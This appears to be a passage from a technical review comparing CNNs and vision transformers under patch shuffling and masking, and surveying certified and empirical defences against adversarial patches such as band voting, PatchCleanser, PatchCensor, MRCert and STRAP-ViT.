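A ViT avoids the seams but still receives wrong positions. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of patch $i$, $p_i$ for its position embedding, and $M$ for the product $W_qW_k^\top$. In the first layer, leaving out the scaling and the normalisation of the tokens, the matching score between two tokens is

$$(e_i+p_i)M(e_j+p_j)^\top = e_iMe_j^\top + e_iMp_j^\top + p_iMe_j^\top + p_iMp_j^\top$$

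Shuffling leaves the first term unchanged, because it compares the contents of the two patches, but changes the other three, which involve positions. For example, if the network has learned to give neighbouring patches extra weight, it gives that weight to patches that shuffling has put side by side.

The damage depends on how much the network relies on the last three terms. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues found that a transformer trained without position embeddings tolerated shuffling better than one trained with them, but shuffling can't protect a transformer that lacks them.

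### Swin and MLP-Mixer

The Swin Transformer is one of two other designs that fall between a ResNet and a plain ViT. Its initial patches are 4 pixels wide, so a shuffle of 16-pixel squares leaves every token's contents intact. But its attention runs inside small windows, 28 pixels wide in the first stage, and after a full shuffle every window contains a seam. Attention can give an unrelated neighbour little weight, which a fixed filter can't do, but tokens from the same object may land in different windows and can't exchange information until later layers. Swin also merges neighbouring tokens in groups of four. The first two merges stay inside a 16-pixel square, but the third joins pieces of four different squares.

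MLP-Mixer cuts the picture into patches as a ViT does, so its first layer has no seams either. It then mixes the patches with learned weights that belong to particular places. In simplified form,

$$y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from place $j$ to place $i$. In attention, the corresponding weight depends partly on the contents of the two tokens and so partly follows a patch when it moves. In MLP-Mixer, a patch that moves from place 3 to place 150 gets the weights for place 150, whatever it shows. Shuffling can therefore disrupt every mixing layer, even though it creates no false edges.

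### Accuracy under shuffling

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) cut 5,000 ImageNet pictures into pieces, shuffled them all, and tested pretrained networks on the results without further training. The table gives accuracy in percent for four networks, each among the smaller ones in its family. ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows several design choices from transformers.

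| Pieces | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshuffled | 96.70 | 97.24 | 96.08 | 97.24 |
| 4 | 90.79 | 95.62 | 92.88 | 95.41 |
| 8 | 82.01 | 93.61 | 88.81 | 93.99 |
| 16 | 67.09 | 89.99 | 81.22 | 90.69 |
| 32 | 33.34 | 80.29 | 63.97 | 85.01 |
| 64 | 10.93 | 63.33 | 45.21 | 76.60 |
| 256 | 1.07 | 7.57 | 3.14 | 25.79 |

The first row is well above these networks' usual ImageNet accuracy of about 80%, so the 5,000 pictures must be easier than average.

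At every level of shuffling, ResNet-50 does worst, as the seams would suggest, but ConvNeXt-T, the other CNN, beats ViT-S. So whether a network is a CNN or a transformer doesn't predict how well it tolerates shuffling.

Part of ViT-S's accuracy loss comes from the size of the pieces. When a 224-pixel picture is cut into 64 equal squares, each is 28 pixels wide, so the seams run through about two thirds of the ViT's 16-pixel patches. With 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, they run through every patch. Swin's 4-pixel patches fit exactly into a 28-pixel square. Naseer and colleagues saw the same effect in DeiT, whose accuracy under shuffling peaked when the pieces matched its patches. A defender who permutes a ViT's tokens always gets this match, so the last rows overstate how much accuracy ViT-S would lose under a full permutation.

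Seams can't explain why ConvNeXt does so well, though. Its first layer cuts the picture into separate 4-pixel squares, but its next filters each cover 7 by 7 of those squares. With 28-pixel pieces, about 98% of those windows straddle a seam, compared with 38% of the windows in ResNet-50's first layer. Yet ConvNeXt-T keeps nearly six times as much accuracy as ResNet-50. Counting seams shows where the damage enters a network, but not how much accuracy the network keeps.

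*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* reports results for one CNN, ResNet-18, trained in different ways. The accuracies below count only pictures that the network classified correctly before the shuffle. The undertrained network is a control trained only on ordinary images. Its clean accuracy on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, is 69.04%, which is closer to the adversarially trained network's 66.41% than to the normal network's 83.32%.

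| Dataset | Training | 2 × 2 pieces | 4 × 4 pieces | 8 × 8 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | Normal | 84.76 | 51.50 | 10.84 |
| Caltech-256 | Undertrained | 75.59 | 33.41 | 6.03 |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 58.13 | 20.14 | 7.70 |
| TinyImageNet | Normal | 66.73 | 24.87 | 4.48 |
| TinyImageNet | Undertrained | 59.22 | 23.62 | 4.38 |
| TinyImageNet | Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 41.08 | 16.05 | 6.83 |

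Moderate shuffling reduces accuracy more after adversarial training, and lower clean accuracy explains only part of the extra loss. The study attributes the rest to a greater reliance on shapes and outlines, which shuffling breaks up. A defender combining adversarial training with patch permutation on a CNN could therefore shuffle less before accuracy fell too far.

### Accuracy when patches are missing

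Dropping patches separates the older ResNet from the other networks even more clearly. Naseer and colleagues blacked out random squares in ImageNet pictures. With half of the squares black, ResNet50 was 0.1% accurate, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, was 70% accurate. The test doesn't favour the transformer, because the black squares still enter the network as tokens. A defender who left those tokens out, as Gu and colleagues did, might lose even less accuracy.

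Malik and colleagues repeated the test with more networks. With half of the 16-pixel squares missing, ResNet-50 fell to 2.43%, ConvNeXt-T to 70.07%, ViT-S to 85.10% and Swin-T to 91.05%.

Results with few squares missing matter more for a defence, and Gu and colleagues dropped at most 10% of the squares. With that many missing, ResNet-50 lost 21.4 points of accuracy, ConvNeXt-T lost 0.75 and ViT-S lost 0.69. A defender could therefore black out random squares for ConvNeXt and lose about as little accuracy as with a ViT. Gu and colleagues tested patch dropping only on transformers, so their results don't show whether it would also protect a modern CNN.

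The size of the squares also matters. When 8-pixel squares making up half of the picture were missing, ViT-S fell to 25.91% and ConvNeXt-T to 23.89%, while Swin-T kept 85.40%. Each ViT patch contains four such squares, so only about one patch in 16 stays complete.

Naseer and colleagues also measured how much the missing squares changed the features just before the final classifier. With a quarter of the picture missing, the correlation between the features of the complete and damaged pictures was 0.90 for DeiT-B and 0.32 for ResNet50. Random dropping should therefore make the ResNet's scores fluctuate more than DeiT's, which would interfere with a query attack. But the same fluctuations make the network misclassify ordinary pictures, so a defender would have to drop fewer patches.

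### Training on shuffled images

Training a standard CNN on shuffled images from the start doesn't recover all the accuracy lost to shuffling. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, applied one fixed permutation to all training and test images. When the permutation rearranged single pixels, a CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.9% to 57.3%. A fully connected network scored 59.3% either way, because its architecture doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Rearranging larger squares reduced the CNN's accuracy less, but even shuffling a four-by-four grid of squares lowered it considerably.

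In a similar test on CIFAR-100, *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) found that a ViT did equally well on normal and permuted images, while ResNet-18 and VGG-19 were very sensitive to the permutation. Moving patches is equivalent to moving position embeddings, so a ViT that learns its embeddings from scratch can learn a fixed rearrangement of whole patches as easily as the original order. A randomised defence keeps changing the arrangement, so there is no single order for the embeddings to match.

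CNNs lose less accuracy when pixels are shuffled only within small blocks. In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020), shuffling the input within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 4.0 points. Similarly, a ResNet18 lost 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 under AprilPyone and Kiya's keyed shuffle, which used blocks of the same size. Neither result is much evidence about patch permutation, which moves whole blocks.

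### Why the results conflict

Naseer and colleagues found that transformers keep more accuracy than CNNs under shuffling, while Malik and colleagues found that ConvNeXt keeps more than a ViT. In backdoor experiments by Doan and colleagues, shuffling sharply reduced a ViT's clean accuracy. These findings are compatible because the tests differ in more than architecture.

Resolution probably explains much of the disagreement. If a researcher enlarges a CIFAR-10 picture to 224 pixels for a standard ViT, each 16-pixel patch covers only about 2.3 original pixels across. Such a patch shows little more than a colour, whereas a patch of a normal photograph may show an eye or part of a wheel. The ResNet-18 results above also support this explanation. TinyImageNet pictures were enlarged from 64 pixels, and with 4 by 4 pieces the normally trained network kept less than half as much accuracy on them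 as on Caltech-256.

The comparison also depends on which CNN is used. In the table from Malik and colleagues, shuffling harms ResNet-50 more than ViT-S but harms ConvNeXt-T less. Some networks had also been trained or fine-tuned on similarly damaged inputs, while others had not. A fair comparison of the effects of shuffling has to give both networks the same preparation.

### The same ResNet under two training recipes

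*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difference training can make when the architecture stays the same. It compares two versions of ResNet50, one with basic training and one trained using a modern recipe with a longer schedule and stronger augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each network kept after the test pictures were cut into 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 pieces and shuffled.

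| Network | Parameters (millions) | 3 × 3 pieces | 6 × 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 25.6 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 25.6 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 28.6 | 93.8 | 60.6 |
| ConvMixer | 21.1 | 92.0 | 43.7 |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 | 87.0 | 24.0 |
| ViT | 86.6 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| DeiT | 86.6 | 93.8 | 73.0 |
| Swin | 87.8 | 92.4 | 71.3 |

With 6 by 6 pieces, the ViT leads the basic ResNet50 by 36.0 points. Modern training alone closes 34.2 points of that gap and about three quarters of the ResNet50's gap to DeiT. The remaining 11.2 points between the ResNet50 and DeiT could come from architecture, DeiT's training or its size, since DeiT has more than three times as many parameters.

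Training doesn't explain everything in the table. ConvMixer and EfficientNet remained sensitive to shuffling, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that architecture or limited capacity may still matter. The test was also fairly easy, because it used only 16 broad classes and most of its 800 pictures were chosen because a ResNet50 had classified them with high confidence. Some augmentation methods damage pictures in ways that resemble shuffling, so the modern training recipe may have prepared the network for this test.

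*Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* deliberately trained its CNNs to handle unrelated patches, by pasting patches from one training picture into another. ConvNeXt-T then stayed close to Swin-T even as the shuffled pieces became smaller, and ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S had nearly identical accuracy. A CNN can therefore learn to ignore unrelated neighbouring patches, even though its filters still cross every border between patches.

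### Matched training against adversarial attacks

The same problem affects comparisons of robustness to attacks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has a similar number of parameters. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and reached clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%. They attacked both with up to four textured patches that together covered at most 10% of the picture.

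The default training recipe for DeiT-S uses three kinds of strong augmentation, and the default recipe for ResNet-50 uses none of them. RandAug distorts a picture at random, MixUp blends two pictures, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another.

| Network and augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under patch attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9 | 19.7 |
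| ResNet-50, RandAug | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50, MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50, RandAug and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4 | 48.6 |

DeiT-S led by 28.0 points under default training. With the same three augmentations, ResNet-50 led by 0.9 points, but a second training run might well reverse that. ResNet-50 led by a clearer 4.7 points with the best of several recipes tried on it, while DeiT-S kept its standard recipe. These results refute the claim that the 28 points came from attention, but they are weak evidence that CNNs are better.

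CutMix alone added 29.4 points. It trains the network on pictures with a rectangle pasted in from another picture, which has sharp borders like those of an adversarial patch. A shuffled picture also has sharp borders between unrelated pieces, so CutMix may be one reason why networks trained with modern recipes lose less accuracy when pictures are shuffled.

For attacks that change every pixel slightly, Bai and colleagues traced the gap between the architectures to a different cause, the activation function (the non-linear step between layers). After adversarial training, DeiT-S had 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack with pixel changes limited to 4/255, and ResNet-50 had 26.41%. ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 35.51% when they replaced its activation function with GELU, the smoother one that DeiT uses.

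Shao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about architecture. They compared public networks, each trained and tuned by its own designers. The best ViT kept 59.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best CNN kept 16.7%. They argue that a common training recipe may favour one architecture, and experiments by Bai and colleagues support this concern. DeiT-S lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy when trained adversarially with a CNN's recipe, while adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with DeiT's optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). An identical recipe would therefore have put one of the networks at a disadvantage. But comparing separately tuned networks can't separate the effect of architecture from that of tuning, so the matched comparison is still better evidence of whether architecture caused a difference.

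### Separating patches from attention

A CNN can cut a picture into patches without using attention to relate them. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, changed a ResNet-50 step by step into a ConvNeXt and adversarially trained each version in the same way, with perturbations limited to 4/255 per pixel. They then tested each version under that limit and under a limit on the perturbation's overall length (its $\ell_2$ norm), which they hadn't used in training.

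| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, limit per pixel (%) | Robust accuracy, limit on length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| With GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| With non-overlapping first layer | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| With both | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

Replacing the overlapping 7 by 7 windows with separate patches more than doubled robustness to the unfamiliar attack and barely changed robustness to the familiar one. Combining separate patches with GELU improved robustness to both. A first layer built from patches can therefore help without any attention. Croce and Hein suspect that separate patches give an attacker fewer independent directions in which to usefully push the input.

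Transformers kept an advantage in some of their other tests. Under the limit on length, DeiT-S reached 40.1%, compared with 34.3% for a ResNet-50 that had separate patches, GELU and per-channel filters and was trained for longer. Under the per-pixel limit, the ResNet-50 did better, reaching 44.0% against 35.6% for DeiT-S. However, the DeiT-S came from Bai and colleagues, so the two networks were trained differently.

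A stronger patch attack also removed a supposed advantage of CNNs. Fu and colleagues had reported 24.00% accuracy for ResNet-50 when one image patch was attacked. Croce and Hein tried every patch position, concentrated on the most promising ones, and reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 1.2% and DeiT-S's to 0.0%. After adversarial training, DeiT-S was more robust, with 21.4% accuracy compared with 14.5% for ResNet-50.

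### Confounds in the results for random defences

None of these matched comparisons included a randomised defence, and the studies of such defences didn't match the networks' training. Training could therefore explain part of the difference that Gu and colleagues found.

Their ResNet50 had a clean accuracy of 75.86%, close to the 76.9% that Bai and colleagues got from a plain recipe without strong augmentation. It was probably an older version of the network, the kind that loses the most accuracy under shuffling. Their ViT-small had 81.40%, the same figure that Malik and colleagues give for ViT-S, so both groups probably used the same public weights, which came from a more modern recipe. Old training may therefore be part of the reason that shuffling "does not work well" on a ResNet. Burgert and colleagues' modern ResNet50 might stay accurate enough under shuffling to make the defence usable,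 but the shuffling might still not stop an attack.

Old training is a less convincing explanation for the results with added noise. The ResNet50 that Nguyen and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of 80.37%, which suggests a modern recipe, yet it was much less robust than the ViT to Square Attack on ImageNet when the noise reduced both models' clean accuracy by similar amounts. But equal clean accuracy doesn't imply equal training. ResNet-50 variants with clean accuracies between 75.7% and 77.5% had accuracies from 19.7% to 52.4% under Bai and colleagues' patch attack. The networks that Nguyen and colleagues compared may have differed in augmentation, pretraining data and activation function, each of which could affect how sharply the scores change with an attacker's step.

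Testing the same random defence on a ResNet-50 with basic training, a ResNet-50 with modern training and a ConvNeXt with the same modern training would separate these causes. If the second network were better protected than the first, the difference would be due to training. Any further gain with the ConvNeXt would point to design choices other than attention.

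## Defences that mask or alter an attacked region

The threat model for adversarial patches lets the attacker change anything inside one small region of the picture but nothing outside it. If a defender hides that region, only unaltered pixels remain. The defender doesn't know where the region is, but can classify many partly hidden versions of the picture and calculate how many of them the attacker could have affected. Some of these defences come with a mathematical proof of robustness, which patch permutation lacks. The proved results are often better for transformers, even though adversarial patches fool an undefended transformer more easily than a matched ResNet.

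### From random masks to every mask

The simplest version hides random parts of the picture, classifies each result and takes a vote. Estimating the vote reliably takes many random samples. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, report that such methods need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as an ordinary network. They credit Levine and Feizi with replacing the random samples with a complete list of views in 2020. Each view shows one vertical band of the picture and hides the rest. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a band can start at any of 224 columns, wrapping round at the edge. The network classifies all 224 views, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

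This procedure contains no randomness, so an attacker has nothing to average over. The complete list also makes a proof possible. Let each band be $b$ pixels wide, and let the adversarial patch be $m$ pixels wide with its left edge in column $p$. A band that starts in column $s$ touches the adversarial patch only if

$$p-b+1 \le s \le p+m-1$$

At most $\Delta = m+b-1$ bands satisfy this, and the attack leaves all the other views unchanged. In the worst case, every affected view switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up. The winner then loses $\Delta$ votes and the runner-up gains $\Delta$, so the result is safe if

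$$n_1 - n_2 > 2\Delta$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two classes' votes.

An adversarial patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of the picture. With 19-pixel bands, it touches at most 50 of the 224 views, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. An attacker could reduce a result of 150 votes to 40 to 100 votes to 90, but the winner would stay the same. A result of 130 to 60 has no certificate because the attacker might turn it into 80 to 110, although a real attack might not change that many votes.

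Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defended network classifies correctly and with a lead too large for any attack within the threat model to overturn. It is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under those attacks, even if the attacker knows the network and the defence.

### Why tokens make narrow bands cheaper

A 19-pixel band usually overlaps two columns of a ViT's 16-pixel image patches, but it overlaps three in 2 of its 16 possible positions relative to the patch grid. Each column contains 14 image patches, so the network can process only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. These tokens keep their position embeddings, and Salman and colleagues found that leaving out the fully masked tokens barely changed accuracy.

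The ResNets in their comparison processed the full grid for every view, including the hidden pixels. A CNN could in principle process a band alone as a very narrow picture, because a band is a rectangle without a hole, but it would then need the band's original position supplied some other way.

Most of the ViT's speed advantage comes from dropping tokens. For 1,024 pictures, the defence took 149.5 seconds with a ResNet-50 and 14.0 seconds with ViT-S, the small ViT, so ViT-S was 10.7 times as fast. Without any defence, it was already 1.7 times as fast. The remaining factor of 6.4 is close to the reduction in tokens, since an average band needs about 30 of the 196.

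### Band voting on transformers and ResNets

Salman and colleagues fine-tuned transformers and ResNets on images that were hidden except for one band, then certified the models' robustness on ImageNet to adversarial patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Seconds per 1,024 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
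| ViT-S | 22 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |

The transformer has higher certified accuracy in both pairs, by 13.3 points in the smaller pair and 10.2 in the larger. Widening ViT-B's bands to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged at 38.2%. With the wider bands, certification requires a lead of more than 136 votes, but the network classifies each view more reliably.

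Using only every tenth band cut ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds and its certified accuracy to 36.9%. The certified accuracy was also 36.9% for smaller adversarial patches covering 1% of the picture, probably because an adversarial patch of either size touches at most five of the remaining bands when it is away from the edges.

These networks matched in size, but the ViTs started from DeiT's public weights and the ResNets from the standard public ones. DeiT's training recipe includes CutMix and other strong augmentation, which greatly improved a ResNet-50's resistance to adversarial patches in experiments by Bai and colleagues. Some of the transformers' lead may therefore come from training.

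A second comparison, in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022), gives more reason for doubt. Chen, Li and colleagues tested the same kind of band voting on other networks, with longer fine-tuning, and built ECViT, an efficient version of the ViT. The table gives their results for 37-pixel bands and the same adversarial patch size.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Seconds per 1,024 pictures |
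|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.60 | 21.86 | 69.00 |
| ViT-S | 69.01 | 28.07 | 87.13 |
| ECViT-S | 69.88 | 29.74 | 23.54 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 74.89 | 36.69 | 567.75 |
| ViT-B | 74.68 | 31.88 | 136.75 |
| ECViT-B | 78.58 | 41.70 | 40.50 |

Attention alone does not guarantee higher certified accuracy or faster certification. ResNeXt-101, a CNN of nearly the same size as ViT-B, has 4.8 points more certified accuracy. Plain ViT-S is slower than ResNet-50 here because it also processes the hidden tokens.

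The same type of network also scores differently in the two studies. With 37-pixel bands, ViT-B reached 38.2% certified accuracy in the tests by Salman and colleagues and 31.88% in those by Chen and colleagues. With 19-pixel bands, ResNet-50 scored higher in the second study, at 23.53% compared with 18.3% in the first. Differences in training and voting rules can evidently shift certified accuracy by five or six percentage points, about half the gap between the architectures in the first study.

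ECViT changes how the ViT is trained and how its attention works. During training, the network receives part of a picture and must reconstruct the tokens of a larger part as well as classify the picture. The visible part shrinks in three stages, from about 60% of the picture to 30% and then to a single band. ECViT also restricts attention to the tokens within one band, so it can process several separate bands in one pass. With 37-pixel bands, it needs about 37 passes instead of 224. Compared with plain ViT-B, these changes added 9.8 points of certified accuracy and made the defence 3.4 times as fast.

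### Small masks for any classifier

Leaving only a 19-pixel band visible hides more than 90% of the picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides only enough to cover the adversarial patch. To defend a 224-pixel picture against a 32-pixel adversarial patch, it uses a 6 by 6 grid of overlapping masks, each 64 pixels wide and hiding about 8% of the picture. At least one of the 36 masks completely covers the adversarial patch, wherever it lies.

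PatchCleanser doesn't know in advance which mask covers the attacked region, so it first classifies the picture under each of 36 masks. If all 36 views get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each view that disagrees with the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If a view's label stays the same under all the second masks, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no view passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

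The proof requires only that the network classify the untouched picture correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker then adds an adversarial patch. If the first mask covers the patch, the view is the same as for the untouched picture, so the network gives the correct label, both before and after any second mask is added. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks covers it and restores the correct label, so the network can't give the same wrong label under every second mask. A wrong label can't appear in all 36 first views either. If it appears in only a majority of them, the correct label is among those PatchCleanser tests, and PatchCleanser returns it.

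The condition involves only the network's outputs, so the proof holds for any architecture. On ImageNet, against adversarial patches of the same size, a ViT had 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy, and a ResNet had 81.6% and 53.0%. ResMLP, which splits the image into patches but has no attention, had 79.4% and 53.8%. Splitting the image into patches was evidently not enough to match the ViT, but the three networks also differed in training and in undefended accuracy.

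Double masking is slow, taking the ViT about 0.67 seconds per picture at full strength. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

### Warnings instead of corrections

Some defences guarantee only that the system will detect an attack. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) runs a ViT repeatedly, each time blocking attention to a different group of tokens. Together, the groups cover every possible position of the adversarial patch. If any run's prediction differs from the original, the system issues a warning.

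If the network classifies the untouched picture correctly in every run, then after an attack at least one run still gives the correct label, because it excludes the adversarial patch. If the attacked picture gets a wrong label, that run's label differs from it and triggers the warning.

PatchCensor needs no retraining. Huang and colleagues report 81.8% clean accuracy and 67.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for adversarial patches covering 2% of the picture. Under PatchCensor's rule, the 14.7-point difference consists of ordinary pictures that it labels correctly but also flags with a false warning. An attacker can also force a warning every time, which is a serious weakness in a driverless car with nobody to take over.

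Certified detection rates such as PatchCensor's 67.1% are not comparable with certified accuracies for returning the correct label, because detection is easier to prove. Xiang and colleagues ran an older detection method, Minority Reports, with the same masks as PatchCleanser. Minority Reports reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. But at a clean accuracy of about 84%, both methods had a certified accuracy of roughly 60%.

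### The best certified results so far

Small masks have largely overtaken bands. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that masking methods now certify more images than voting methods. The latest comparison on ImageNet, in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found the same. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, had 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy against 32-pixel adversarial patches. Three transformer defences based on voting had 69.3% to 71.4% clean and 38.3% to 41.4% certified accuracy.

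*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures, with certified accuracy of 75.5% for a ViT and 69.8% for a ResNet when the adversarial patch covers 2% of the picture. The defence also works on any architecture. It uses a single round of masks, placed so that at least six of them cover any adversarial patch. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

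The published theorems prove only that the masks cover the adversarial patch, not that this voting rule returns the correct label. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, this setting needs 1,176 masks, and the attacker may influence all but six of the views. If the correct label appeared seven times and one wrong label filled the other 1,169 views, the rule would return the wrong label. The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports reached for detection alone, so it may measure only how often a defender could notice an attack.

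Among the defences that fully prove the correct label, the highest of these certified accuracies is 64.9%, with 82.4% clean accuracy. Lyu and colleagues quote it for a ViT trained with Greedy Cutout, a method from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) that trains networks to handle PatchCleanser's masks.

Training can matter even more on other kinds of picture. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to a ResNet-50 that classifies German road signs. With normal training, its certified accuracy was only 4.8%. A single mask can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, making the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the same network on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, usually placed near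 the centre, raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%. Each result comes from one training run and 2,000 test images, but a gain of 55 points is too large to be chance.

### Certifying a picture that may already be under attack

Certified accuracy is measured on labelled test pictures that nobody has attacked. In use, pictures arrive without labels, and some may already have been attacked. Zhou and colleagues prove that, without that information, earlier masking defences can't certify a picture they would otherwise have certified once it has been successfully attacked. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label for the attacked picture, but it can't certify it. Its certificate requires the network to make the same prediction on every masked view, and the mask that covers the adversarial patch changes the prediction.

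MRCert uses up to four masks at once to get round this. It looks for a first mask that keeps the label the same wherever three more masks are placed. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel adversarial patches. MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the attacked pictures that fooled the undefended network, while PatchCURE certified none. With 32-pixel adversarial patches, MRCert's figure was 24.8%. However, the extra masks reduced certified accuracy on untouched pictures to 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE.

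### Altering suspicious tokens: STRAP-ViT

STRAP-ViT, the defence that randomly alters suspicious tokens, has no proof. To score a token, Chattopadhyay and colleagues turn its values into a list $p$ with a softmax, and average such lists over clean pictures to get a reference $q$ for that position. The score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12 H(p)-\tfrac12 H(q)$$

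where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a list spreads its weight. The divergence is zero if the two lists are identical and grows as they differ.

STRAP-ViT then changes the tokens with the highest scores, using up to three transformations. The first shrinks a token with overly large values to fit within a set limit. The second multiplies the token by a matrix that reduces its length, then adds a constant. The third replaces the token's values with their softmax. For each token, the defence randomly selects one, two or all three transformations and their order, which gives 15 possible sequences.

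Chattopadhyay and colleagues say it is enough to alter tokens covering half of the adversarial patch. Their smallest setting, two tokens, can't cover half of the adversarial patches they tested. Two tokens cover at most 512 pixels, while a 40-by-40-pixel adversarial patch contains 1,600, so covering half of it takes at least four tokens.

Against 40-pixel adversarial patches, the defence restored a ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy to 78.8% for the printed-sticker attack, and raised it from 7.4% to 79.2% for LaVAN and from 31.9% to 77.2% for GDPA. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

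These attackers did not adapt to the detector. In the adaptive test, where the attacker knew the defence, accuracy fell by at most 15% from the clean baseline. If Chattopadhyay and colleagues mean percentage points, the lowest accuracy was about 65%. They don't say how many steps the attack took or how many random draws it averaged over, so a stronger attack might lower accuracy further.

### What a proof adds to a test

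STRAP-ViT's 78.8% is its accuracy against one attack that was not designed to counter the defence, while PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a lower bound on its accuracy against every attack with an adversarial patch of the stated size. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare these two figures and conclude that STRAP-ViT, their defence, is better. The adaptive test gives a fairer comparison. STRAP-ViT's accuracy in that test is about 65%, not far above PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 59.0% for adversarial patches covering 3% of the picture, which is nearly the size of a 40-pixel patch.

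A certified figure can also be much lower than the accuracy a defender would see in practice. When Saxena and colleagues attacked their specially trained ResNet-50, the defended network kept 85.7% accuracy, compared with a certified 60.0%. The attack targeted the undefended network, so 85.7% is probably too high, and the worst case lies between the two figures. The normally trained network had 74.6% accuracy with PatchCleanser and 76.6% without it, so masking images can slightly reduce a network's accuracy if it isn't prepared for masking.

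### Several adversarial patches and whole-image changes

Each proof holds only for the attacker it describes. In band voting, two separate 32-pixel adversarial patches can touch 100 views, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224. Three patches can touch 150 views, and no lead is large enough. The guarantee also depends on the patch's shape. A vertical strip 32 pixels wide touches no more bands than a square of that width, but a horizontal line one pixel high across the whole picture touches all of them. Chen and colleagues list their method's assumption of a square patch as a limitation.

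PatchCleanser can handle two adversarial patches by using pairs of masks instead of single masks. The network must then classify the picture correctly under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, this raises the number of combinations to check from 666 to 82,251. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Against any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, it was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square. According to Zhou and colleagues, neither PatchCURE nor the best voting method can certify any 224-pixel picture against two larger patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

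The only evidence on how STRAP-ViT handles several adversarial patches is empirical, and part of it is doubtful. The results for two, three and four patches are identical to those for single GDPA patches of three sizes, which suggests a copying error. With five patches, where the result has no such duplicate, the defence altered eight tokens and raised accuracy from 3.1% to 73.4%.

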